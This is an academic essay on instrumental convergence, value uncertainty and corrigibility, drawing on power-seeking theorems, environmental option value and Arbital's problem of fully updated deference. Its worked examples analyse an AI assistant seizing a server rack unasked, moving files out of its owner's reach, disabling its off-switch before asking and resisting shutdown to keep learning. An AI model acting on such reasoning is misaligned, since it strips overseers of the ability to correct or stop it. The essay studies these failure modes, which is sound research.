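If absolute power isn't available, the first two positions tie at 2/3. An agent that asks which sort of utility function is right can expect 3/4, so the answer is worth the difference, 1/12. When goals favour different kinds of power, the agent therefore has a reason to ask, but only about which kind to get.

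Absolute power removes that reason, since no utility function over the outcomes ranks any position above it. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that the gaps in his rankings are little comfort if we expect machines to have a good chance of gaining that much power. We can infer much less from convergence about machines in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope to get close to total control, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life.

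Risk can also give the agent a reason to ask. Suppose the agent has to gamble for absolute power, and with probability $q$ it fails and gets an outcome worth 0. The gamble is then worth $1-q$ whichever utility function is right. If the right function is easy to please, the agent shouldn't gamble, because it can guarantee a score of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome. If the function is hard to please, the gamble is better than the alternatives whenever $q$ is below one half. When $q$ is 20%, an agent that doesn't ask would gamble and expect a score of 0.8, but it could expect 0.9 by asking first. For any $q$ up to one third, asking raises the expected score by $q/2$.

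A weak agent therefore has a reason to find out how ambitious it ought to be, but this reason weakens as the agent becomes surer of winning and disappears at $q = 0$. A hypothesis about something the table leaves out, such as what happens to everybody else, could still make a very capable agent hesitate.

Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together, each so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others'. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They say an AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.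 An AI that thinks its values might include such concern for others has something to weigh against gaining the last increments of control.

### Counting goals and training them

Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open as favour shutdown. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two ways to apply this result to a real machine. The internal reading applies it to one agent with given beliefs about its reward, but that agent's choice doesn't depend on permuted beliefs it doesn't hold. On the external reading, the designers or the training environment could easily have been different enough to give the agent a permuted reward function. Thorstad objects that this assumes the designers have very little control over what they build.

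He compares the argument to a choice between helping an old lady, insulting her, mugging her and murdering her. Most permutations of a decent person's values favour harming her, and adding blackmail and a dozen other crimes to the list would raise that share. But it isn't luck that a decent person helps her, and a longer list of crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

Thorstad's other example changes the environment instead of the agent. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states, there are nine others, and all the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, then the best state is in Dreamland 92% of the time. By the counting argument, agents should then enter Dreamland voluntarily, which would make the danger easy to fix. If we reply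 that any sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, we are no longer predicting its behavior by counting states. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* sets a similar limit on the results. It describes a regularity across many goals and isn't advice on when to seek power for one's own goals.

The best reply is that people who worry about badly chosen goals don't need to count anything, because training sometimes goes wrong in ways we can observe. Thorstad discusses several cases in his 2026 paper. One agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped so fast in new surroundings that it caused deforestation. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple and that no known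 case comes close to a machine that would disempower humanity.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a capable model wouldn't take a careless instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how a model would behave with a long task, tools and an obstacle, because describing the right action is easier than taking it. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects either to be badly lacking has to argue for it.

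The gap between understanding and motivation should be narrower for an agent built to pursue whatever people want. If the design works, anything the agent learns about human values updates its posterior and affects its choices. Thorstad thinks that the true moral value function would decisively favour shutdown over permanently disempowering humanity. An agent that gave this function even a modest probability could have a strong reason to ask before disabling its off-switch, and one that gave it a high probability would leave the switch alone without asking. But this restraint comes from the content of human values, not from the mistake Thorstad finds in the counting argument. Even if that argument about random goals is mistaken, an agent can still give no probability to the value function he describes.

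Training could also produce a machine with a fixed goal that doesn't depend on human values, such as collecting keys. Its owner could then tell it everything about her preferences without changing what it is trying to do. Evidence that training usually gives machines harmless goals would be reassuring in that case, but it would have no bearing on whether a machine uncertain about human values would ask before acquiring power.

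### Promoting a goal and keeping it

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin considers probabilistic accounts, which tie promotion to making the goal more likely, and accounts based on how well an action fits the goal. He argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence.

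One difficulty is that "power promotes most goals" can be true on one comparison and false on another. This is easy to see when promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved. Taking the rack by stealth makes the project more likely to succeed than leaving the rack idle, but perhaps no more likely than renting it openly. The claim about asking avoids this problem because it compares each act with every alternative under each hypothesis.

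Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow recovers. The usual argument is that a rational agent will protect its goals because it is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. They reply that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time anything goes undone, it no longer has that goal.

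An expected-utility maximiser has an answer to this, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. This is why Sia kept its desires two times out of three. Even such an agent sometimes does better to change, as another of Gallow's examples shows. Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want to press only the other, so it gains nothing by protecting its present desire.

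This dispute is about keeping goals and doesn't affect the argument about resources. An agent that could drop its goal tomorrow without being irrational still has the goal today, and the rack still helps it pursue that goal. The assistant's three hypotheses are beliefs about what the owner wants, so it can give up two of them on the evidence while keeping its goal of doing what she wants.

### Goals that are bounded, short-term or about how things are done

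A more direct objection is that useful goals are often modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia doesn't need to improve its own reasoning, hoard resources or use your atoms for something else, and doing any of these would delay the milk.

People sometimes reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire resources so easily that even a modest goal would justify doing so. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and since the argument assumes nothing about what the agent wants, we can't assume that its costs are low. This is a fair answer about Sia. But for an agent that knows it is fetching milk, we can estimate how many minutes it would lose by acquiring resources, and a faster agent does lose fewer.

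Time pressure can give the assistant a reason to ask something, but perhaps not whether it may take the rack. Suppose the rack takes a day to set up, and there is a 20% chance that the owner needs a result tonight. If she does, taking the rack makes things worse by 5. Otherwise, taking it gains 20. A perfect answer is worth 20% of 5, or 1, and the assistant can get all of that by asking "When do you need this?" If the owner replies "Friday", it takes the rack, and she never learns that it was deciding whether to do so.

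Bounded goals help even less. Suppose every project has a maximum score of 10, which the present machines are sure to reach. The rack then neither helps nor harms, so taking it and leaving it are tied under every hypothesis, and asking is worth nothing. If running the rack uses a little electricity, the assistant will leave it alone without asking. Asking has value only when the assistant is unsure whether the goal is bounded. If there is a 50% chance that it is, and the electricity counts as a loss of 1, a perfect answer is worth 0.5. The bound must also limit the value of being more certain that the goal is met, or the agent may gather resources for endless checks, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

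The third kind of goal concerns how an agent gets its results. In a reply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Thorstad proposes that an agent could estimate the probability, $\gamma$, that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic. The agent could then multiply the act's utility by $\gamma$, or ignore every act whose $\gamma$ falls below some threshold. He offers these as simple fixes that a defender of the theorems would have to rule out. He doesn't discuss asking, but both fixes affect it.

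Multiplying by $\gamma$ has the same effect as adding a value hypothesis, with probability $1-\gamma$, under which the act is worth nothing. Suppose the assistant already knows which project the owner wants, so that taking the rack is worth 30 and leaving it is worth 10, and it puts $\gamma$ for taking the rack at 60%. Taking the rack without asking is then worth 18, which is still more than leaving it. If the assistant can find out for certain how people would judge the act, it can expect 60% of 30 plus 40% of 10, or 22, so asking is worth 4 more than taking the rack unasked. A real catastrophe would be much worse than zero, so asking would be worth more with a realistic figure.

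The threshold has a larger effect. With a threshold of 99%, the assistant may not take the rack without asking, so it gets only 10 if it doesn't ask. If it asks, it can still expect 22, so the answer is now worth 12. But both rules rely on the assistant's own estimate of $\gamma$. If it is certain that nobody could object to its taking the rack, it sets $\gamma$ at 100% and takes the rack without asking under either rule.

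## Keeping options open when some choices cannot be undone

An agent deciding whether to give up its shutdown option benefited from asking first only because the choice was permanent. Economists studied the same effect of irreversibility in the 1970s, when they analyzed whether to build on wild land of uncertain future value.

### Roads, forests and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce the net benefit of a development, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are neutral about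 risk.

Suppose a planner can build a permanent road through a forest today or wait one period. Building today brings a benefit of 2 in the first period. By the second period, everyone will know how much the public values the forest, and the road will then be worth either 10 or −6, with equal probability.

It is better to wait than to build today. Building today has an expected value of 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, while waiting has an expected value of 5, because the planner can find out whether the road is worthwhile before deciding whether to build it. If the planner waited but still decided on today's information, the expected value would be only 2, which is less than that of building today.

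Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the two-period model behind this result. Let $B_2(1)$ be the second-period benefit with the development and $B_2(0)$ the benefit without it. The option value of not developing yet is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_2(0), B_2(1)\}\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_2(0)],\, \mathbb{E}[B_2(1)]\big\},$$

which is 5 − 2 = 3 for the road. This is the value of perfect information again, for a planner who has not yet built anything, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity that does depend on attitudes to risk. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

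However, the planner shouldn't pay 3 for the chance to wait. Waiting is worth 5 and building today is worth 4, so the right to postpone the decision is worth only 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who preserves the forest (3 here) from the net value of preserving it when learning is possible (1 here). Fisher argued that the two are equal, but his subtraction works only if the planner would have waited even without expecting to learn. An agent deciding whether to pause and ask needs the smaller figure, because it determines how much delay the agent should accept.

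The possible benefit of 10 does not affect the decision, because a planner who waits can still build the road later. If it were 1,000, building today would be worth 499 and waiting 500. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the general rule for such problems, which is to build today only if the first-period benefit exceeds the expected second-period loss. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. If the first-period benefit were 4 instead of 2, the planner should build today.

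### A preference for larger menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers somebody who chooses between sets of options and will later pick one item from the chosen set. This person never prefers a set to a larger set that contains it, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Someone who knew exactly what she would want later would value each set by its best item, so the combination would be worth only as much as the better of the two. Kreps proved that we can represent the first person's choices as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

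An agent with several value hypotheses that expects to learn which is right really is in this position. It should value a set of options $M$ at

$$V(M) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in M} U_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of hypothesis $U_i$. (POWER uses the same kind of average to measure what a position is worth before the agent learns its reward function.)

The owner's assistant gives its three projects probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose the extra rack adds 10 to the right project and nothing to the others. A rack set up only for forecasts is worth 5, and one set up only for enzymes is worth 3. A rack that can do either is worth 8, and one that can serve any of the three projects is worth 10. None of the assistant's utility functions gives any weight to flexibility or control, yet it would give up as much as 5 to keep the rack uncommitted. If it expected to learn nothing more about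 which project is right, it would assign the rack to forecasts and give up nothing to keep the other options open.

An agent that distrusts its later choices may prefer to have fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter might choose a restaurant that serves no dessert. An AI that expected to misread later evidence could likewise have a reason to limit its options. But the assistant expects to become better informed and to use the information well, so it sees no benefit in having fewer options.

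### Taking first or asking first

We can now give the assistant an irreversible choice. It can take the rack today and learn later how best to use it, which is worth 10 under its ordinary hypotheses. There is also a hypothesis, with probability $q$, that taking the rack harms people, for a loss of $L$. Leaving the rack alone scores 0. Asking first costs 1 in delay and reveals whether the harmful hypothesis is right, in which case the assistant leaves the rack alone. The two plans have expected utilities of

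$$\text{take now: } 10(1-q) - Lq, \qquad \text{ask first: } 10(1-q) - 1.$$

Asking first is therefore better when $Lq$ exceeds 1.

Suppose the loss is 100 if the harm is permanent, and 5 if the assistant can undo most of the harm by returning the rack when it discovers its mistake. The assistant should then ask first when $q$ is above 1% in the irreversible case and above 20% in the mostly reversible one.

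| Probability of harm ($q$) | Ask first | Take now, irreversible ($L=100$) | Take now, mostly reversible ($L=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 9.45 | 9.93 |
| 2% | 8.80 | 7.80 | 9.70 |
| 10% | 8.00 | −1.00 | 8.50 |
| 25% | 6.50 | −17.50 | 6.25 |

If $q$ is above 90%, the assistant should leave the rack alone without asking, because permission is too unlikely to justify the delay. Below that point, the benefit of 10 doesn't affect the choice between taking and asking, because the assistant can still collect it after waiting, as with the road.

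The loss is limited to 5 only if the assistant finds out about the harm and returns the rack. If there is a 10% chance that it never finds out, the expected loss under the harmful hypothesis is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, and the assistant should ask whenever $q$ is above about 7%. So an action that is reversible in principle may deserve almost as much caution as a permanent one if nobody is likely to notice that it needs reversing.

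Irreversibility makes an existing doubt matter more, but it doesn't create one. If $q$ is zero, the assistant still takes the rack without asking.

### When waiting closes off options

Delay can also have irreversible effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of polluted lakes. If pollution drives out the trout, another species may take their place, and the trout may not return even when the water is clean again. A government that controls pollution now can relax the controls later if the lake turns out to be safe or people turn out not to care about it, but a government that waits may be unable to bring back the trout. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that an early action should be given extra weight if it keeps future choices open, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

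Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls this attitude "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". One of his finance examples is an investor who buys land known to contain gold that currently costs too much to mine. Owning the land gives her the option to mine it if the cost falls. An AI that doesn't yet know what it should do with computers, energy or money can have the same reason to acquire them.

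To include this in the example, let $s$ be the probability that somebody else takes the rack before the owner answers. Asking is now worth $10(1-s)(1-q) - 1$, and it is better than taking the rack at once only if

$$Lq > 1 + 10s(1-q).$$

If $s$ is 50%, the threshold for $q$ rises from 1% to about 5.7% when the harm is irreversible, and from 20% to 60% when it is mostly reversible. The rack's value does affect the decision once the rack might disappear. If the benefit is 1,000 instead of 10 and the rack has only a 1% chance of disappearing, the threshold for irreversible harm is 10%, ten times as high as when the rack was sure to remain available. An agent that expects rivals to claim a very large prize will therefore accept a much greater risk of permanent harm than one that can come back for it later.

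The two kinds of irreversibility can occur in the same decision. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that would permanently end the emission of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of \$2 billion. The expected benefit is \$2.5 billion, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should adopt the policy now. But in ten years it will learn whether each ton of pollutant does \$10 or \$30 of damage a year, with equal probability. If it waits, it can avoid spending the money if the damage is low. With Pindyck's figures, waiting is better by \$87 million.

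If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, past emissions do more lasting damage, and adopting the policy now is better than waiting by \$162 million. Pindyck then returns to the original decay rate and makes the government more uncertain about damages, which could be \$0 or \$40, with the same average as before. This makes waiting better by \$506 million, and it is still better by \$341 million with the slower decay.

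The extra uncertainty makes the government more reluctant to spend money that it can't get back, which prolongs the pollution. This complicates the claim that uncertainty makes agents conservative, since avoiding one irreversible loss can allow another. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* finds the same conflict in a model with no final period. The unrecoverable cost of a policy favours a later or weaker policy, while lasting environmental damage favours an earlier or stronger one. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) likewise finds that the effect on initial investment depends on the direction of the irreversibility. A policy that might be impossible to scale down later should start smaller, and one that might be impossible to scale up should start larger. If both might be impossible, the effect can go either way.

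The simplest results concern all-or-nothing choices like building the road. An assistant that can take any number of servers faces a harder problem, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines when irreversibility still favours keeping more flexibility. This effect can fail if the decision-maker is very unwilling to accept lower benefits in one period for higher benefits in another, but it holds if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. In the road example, that second condition favours waiting, because news about the forest is worth 3 before the planner builds and nothing afterwards. For the assistant, it can favour taking the rack, because news about which project to run on the rack is worth 5 if the assistant controls it and nothing if somebody else does.

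### Learning that requires action

So far, the agent has been able to learn without taking the resources. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. Then the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development.

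Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies the same problem, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The usual reason to hold back can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information. An AI could similarly reason that it needs more computing power to work out what people want, or that the only way to find out whether people object to its taking the rack is to take it.

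Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is typical of environmental decisions. Building on a forest may reveal the profits from development, but biological research is a better way to find out whether the plants have medicinal uses. They also point out that a small development may provide most of the information, so dependent learning needn't justify developing the whole area. Both points apply to the assistant. It can borrow one server to learn how well its software runs on the new hardware, and it can ask the owner whether she minds. It would learn little more by taking the whole rack, unless the owner is unreachable or her answer would be unreliable.

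An agent that expects to learn may also want to stay switched on until it has done so. Whether keeping this option open benefits anyone else again depends on what the agent will do with what it learns.

### Whose options the agent counts

Option value gives an uncertain agent a reason to preserve things it might later discover are valuable. Suppose the assistant could save 1 in storage costs by erasing the company's old research files. If it thinks there is even a 2% chance that losing them would cost the owner 100, it should keep them until it knows more, because it can erase them later but can't get them back once they are erased.

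But the assistant can also preserve the files by moving them to a machine that only it controls. It can then still use them however it later finds best, while the owner can no longer read them or decide what happens to them. The claim that uncertain agents are conservative is therefore more plausible about destroying things than about taking control of them.

The same thing can happen with the rack. Suppose the rack can run either of two jobs next month, and the owner will choose between them if she keeps control. If the assistant takes control, the choice passes to the assistant. In Kreps's terms, its set of options grows and hers shrinks. The expression for $V(M)$ adds up what the assistant could achieve from its own set. The owner's loss affects $V(M)$ only if one of the assistant's utility functions gives a lower score to outcomes in which she has less choice, or if she would have used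 the rack better than the assistant will.

The second possibility can matter a lot when the assistant's learning is imperfect. Suppose the right job is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and each of the two jobs is equally likely to be right. The owner will know which one she needs, but she works more slowly, so the rack is worth 8 if she controls it. The assistant will identify the right job with probability $r$, so the rack is worth $10r$ if the assistant controls it. The owner should keep control if $r$ is below 80%. At 95%, the assistant gains 1.5 by taking control. If the assistant believes that $r$ is 95% when $r$ is really 60%, it takes control and the expected result is 6 instead of 8. The owner also loses the chance to put the right job on the rack herself.

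People may care about making a choice themselves, even if an agent that will learn their preferences perfectly and act on them could choose as well as they would. Suppose the assistant's estimate of 95% is correct, and it adds a hypothesis, with a probability of 10%, that losing control of the rack would reduce the owner's utility by 30. Taking control without asking now has an expected utility of 9.5 − 3 = 6.5. Leaving the rack with her has a utility of 8, so the assistant would do that if it couldn't ask. If it asks whether she minds giving up control, it can take control only when she doesn't. The expected utility of asking is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.35, which is 1.35 more than leaving the rack alone.

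Sunstein's second conception of irreversible harm makes it hard to put a figure like 30 on such a loss. He argues that some environmental losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from losses of money. They aren't infinitely bad, but people who treat them as interchangeable with other losses may misunderstand what has been lost. Somebody who permanently loses control over her company might also see that loss as different in kind from losing money, even if the company does better afterwards. An agent that counted her loss only as a slower project would underestimate $L$.

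## Avoiding shutdown in order to learn first

An agent that expects to learn more about its values has a reason to avoid being switched off before it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this to argue against relying on value uncertainty to keep AI under control. Arbital calls his objection the problem of fully updated deference. An AI has fully updated when it has taken in all the evidence about its values that it can reasonably collect. It then has nothing more to learn from people, so it loses that reason to defer to them. An AI that expects to reach this point may decide to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

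### Five policies, then a sixth

The objection starts from Arbital's case for deference, in which an attempted shutdown counts against one of three equally likely utility functions. Let the three be the owner's projects, and suppose she comes back early and reaches for the power switch while the assistant is working on forecasts. That leaves it with 50% each on enzymes ($U_2$) and the film ($U_3$), and five policies to choose from:

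- carry on with the forecasts
- switch to enzymes
- switch to the film
- do whatever is best on average, given its new probabilities
- shut down and leave the work to her

Let $u_\Delta$ be the outcome the assistant would reach by doing what is best on average, and let $v_i$ be the outcome the owner would reach without it if $U_i$ were right. The assistant prefers to shut down when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_2(u_\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(v_3).$$

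We don't have to check the other three policies, because none of them can beat the one that is best on average. Suppose the assistant can score 100 on the right project, a compromise scores 55 under either hypothesis, and the owner scores 60 by herself.

| Policy | If she wants enzymes | If she wants the film | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to enzymes | 100 | 0 | 50 |
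| Switch to the film | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resist shutdown, learn, then act | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Shutting down is the best of the first five options because the owner knows which project she wants, even though she is much less capable than the assistant. With more hypotheses about what she wants, shutting down could still be best if she were even less capable. If ten projects were equally likely and no compromise beat a guess, the assistant could expect only 10, so it would shut down for an owner who could achieve 11.

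In the last row, which Yudkowsky added, the assistant keeps itself running, finds out which project is right, and then does it. Shutting down would use the owner's knowledge but waste the assistant's skill, whereas this policy uses both. More hypotheses don't help here, because the assistant expects 100 however many it starts with.

If learning leads the assistant to the right project with probability $r$, and resisting shutdown lowers the payoff by $k$, the sixth policy has an expected payoff of $100r - k$. At 95% reliability, shutting down is better only if $k$ exceeds 35. If learning is certain and resisting doesn't lower the payoff, an assistant that is more capable than the owner does better by staying on under each hypothesis. Asking "May I stay on?" therefore has no value to it, for the same reason that permission to take the server rack had none.

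Arbital adds an argument about foresight. A rational agent can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have moved them. If we can predict that an AI will end up wanting to run things without our interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too and will act accordingly from the start. The argument applies only to conclusions shared by all the views the AI might later hold. The assistant can't decide on enzymes today, since it may well choose the film later. But it would have to be running to do either, so it already has a reason to stay running.

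Designers might try to block the sixth policy by making the AI believe it can't learn which utility function is right. Arbital argues that this also removes the reason for deference. Shutting down is attractive only if people would act differently depending on which function is right, and in that case the AI can learn by watching them. If people would do much the same thing whichever function is right, and it would turn out fairly well under every function, the AI could probably find something similar that turned out better. And if the right function has nothing to do with how people behave, the AI has no reason to leave matters to them.

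### Paperclips and staples

In one kind of case, the AI refuses to shut down even if it can't learn anything more. Suppose the two remaining hypotheses are that the universe should contain as many paperclips as possible, and that it should contain as many staples as possible. Filling half the universe with each gives 50% of the maximum under either hypothesis. If the AI shut down, people would make a few paperclips and a few staples and use nearly everything else for other purposes, so the outcome would score close to zero under both hypotheses. The inequality fails, and the AI prefers the compromise to shutting down.

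This result depends partly on the AI being able to divide resources between the goals. If half the resources earn half the score, an even split scores 50. If the score instead grows with the square root of the resources, so that early paperclips count for more than later ones, an even split scores about 71 under both hypotheses. A compromise is much less attractive if half-finished work is useless, as it might be with the owner's projects.

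The other feature is that neither hypothesis comes close to what people want. Arbital's argument for deference works only if people do fairly well under whichever function is right, and nobody's behaviour does well if the right function counts paperclips. A wide range of dissimilar hypotheses helps by making compromises worse, but it can't make up for hypotheses under which people's own choices have almost no value.

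This AI would still give up a lot to learn whether paperclips or staples are the right goal, because the answer would raise its expected score from 50 to 100. But permission to take the universe has no value to it, because it would use all the available matter either way.

### What the AI asks, and when

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* makes this point with a short comic dialogue. An AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers argue that it should let them switch it off, because otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. The AI asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

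The AI asked a sincere question and acted on the answer, which is roughly what supporters of value uncertainty hope for. But it was uncertain only about the colour, so it had no reason to ask about anything else.

An AI may also prefer to delay its questions until nobody can stop it. In the assistant example, suppose the assistant can ask the owner which project she wants while she can still reach the switch. It thinks there is a 75% chance that she answers and lets it continue, for a score of 100, and a 25% chance that she switches it off anyway, for a score of 60. Its expected score from asking now is 90. If it disables the switch before asking, it expects 100 minus any points it loses by disabling the switch, so it will disable the switch if it loses fewer than 10 points by doing so. It asks the same question either way, but once the switch is disabled, the owner no longer has the power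 to act on her own answer.

An AI uncertain of its values may not need to ask at all. The actions it would take to learn depend on how it models the person whose values it is trying to discover.

| Assumption about the person | How the AI learns | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She knows what she wants and knows the AI is listening | She spells out her whole utility function, in effect as a computer program | Nobody can write that program |
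| She knows what she wants but doesn't know about the AI | It watches her choices and arranges revealing ones | It may stage moral dilemmas to get more data |
| She works out what she wants over time | It keeps her alive and collects her moral intuitions as they come | She has to express each intuition in a form it can use |
| It can examine her brain | It studies her until it can predict her choices, including ones she hasn't yet faced | It needs nothing more from her, even if its method is wrong |

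In every row, the person is assumed to reason perfectly. Nobody does, and an AI that assumes otherwise will misread her mistakes as preferences. Only the first row involves anything like an ordinary conversation. In the others, the AI uses her as a source of evidence about what is right. It may treat her well, but that doesn't give her a say in what it does with the evidence.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the extreme version. If a sufficiently advanced AI believes that its true utility function depends on its programmers, by default it takes them apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level, updates on what it finds, and then goes straight ahead with whatever now scores highest. The value of information, as the assistant calculates it, measures only what an answer is worth, not how the agent gets it. Taking people apart lowers a plan's score only if at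 least one of the AI's hypotheses assigns it negative value. An AI that learns from people should quickly find out that they object, but it also needs hypotheses that can represent the objection.

A reader commenting on the Arbital article asks whether harsher hypotheses would make the AI more cautious. If it gave a high probability to utility functions that favour a small target and assign minus a billion to everything else, it might take only small steps until it knew more. It would do so if the present state of the world lay inside the target, because any large action, including dismantling the programmers, would then risk a huge loss. But if the present state might also lie outside the target, the AI loses just as much by holding back, and it has a strong reason to find the target quickly.

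### Mistakes in the rule for learning

So far the AI has been unsure which hypothesis is right but has had a fixed rule for finding out. The programmers may have made a mistake in that rule, which is the main concern of *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper defines an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent must at least let its programmers alter it or turn it off, refrain from deceiving or manipulating them, tend to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

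Soares and his co-authors argue that uncertainty about utility doesn't produce an agent like this, and give a deliberately simple example. Programmers tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and assume that if it does something alarming they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction. If the programmers object to drugging people at all, the AI treats their displeasure as another measurement of satisfaction, which the right dose can improve. The researchers expect the AI to resist any attempt to stop the drugging by turning it off.

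Arbital uses $T$ for the utility function an AI would have after updating on all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. $T$ averages over any uncertainty that remains. If $T$ is far from what people value, the AI has much the same reasons to resist correction as one that had $T$ from the beginning. It also has a reason to stop programmers from changing its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a different utility function.

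The post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* explains why designers can't get this rule from general principles of reasoning. Aliens would use the same Bayes' rule as we do but would want their machines to learn alien values, so designers have to specify which things in the world count as people and how their behaviour reveals their values. This may be easier than writing down the values themselves, but designers can still get it wrong.

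MIRI's more recent material, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describes the task as building an AI that learns preferences while avoiding three failures. The AI might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy, or work out at once where its learning rule will lead and then ignore people who say they got the rule wrong. According to the material, MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, none of whom found a really good idea, though far fewer people have worked on this than on string theory.

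A solution along these lines would need an AI that takes an attempted shutdown as evidence that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has learned everything it can. But it's hard to say why the AI wouldn't update on that evidence too, and then trust the updated conclusion. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus problem, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Some non-standard decision theories can represent that situation, but it isn't clear that any of them gives designers a way of reasoning they could use here. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate goal that outranks the task, instead of deriving it from uncertainty.

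### Would the AI be wrong to resist?

Defenders of value uncertainty can answer Yudkowsky by asking whether the AI is right that shutdown would be bad. His example leaves people's true utility function out of the three candidates, and no supporter of the approach thinks it would work with the true function ruled out from the start. Suppose we add the true function, with a reasonable probability, and the AI still concludes that it will do better than people would. If its beliefs are accurate, it will do better by people's own standards, and switching it off would be a mistake. Otherwise, its starting probabilities are wrong or it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Either fault would cause trouble whether or not the AI planned to update.

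Anyone who accepts this reply still has to find a good prior and a reliable way to learn from behaviour. It may be extremely hard to build a working system whose prior includes the true function. Developers also tend to select systems for getting things done, and a system can be very effective while holding false beliefs about people.

Rohin Shah takes a similar view in the comments on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, writing that he doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. One of his worries is that the AI's hypotheses won't include the true function. He links this to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which shows that programming errors in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He would be content with an AI that resisted shutdown if it had the right hypotheses and read the evidence correctly.

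On Arbital, Yudkowsky's side makes the matching concession that if designers knew how to specify a prior that reliably led to human values, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed. They could then get any caution they wanted by telling it true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that it will do better if it waits a month and learns more.

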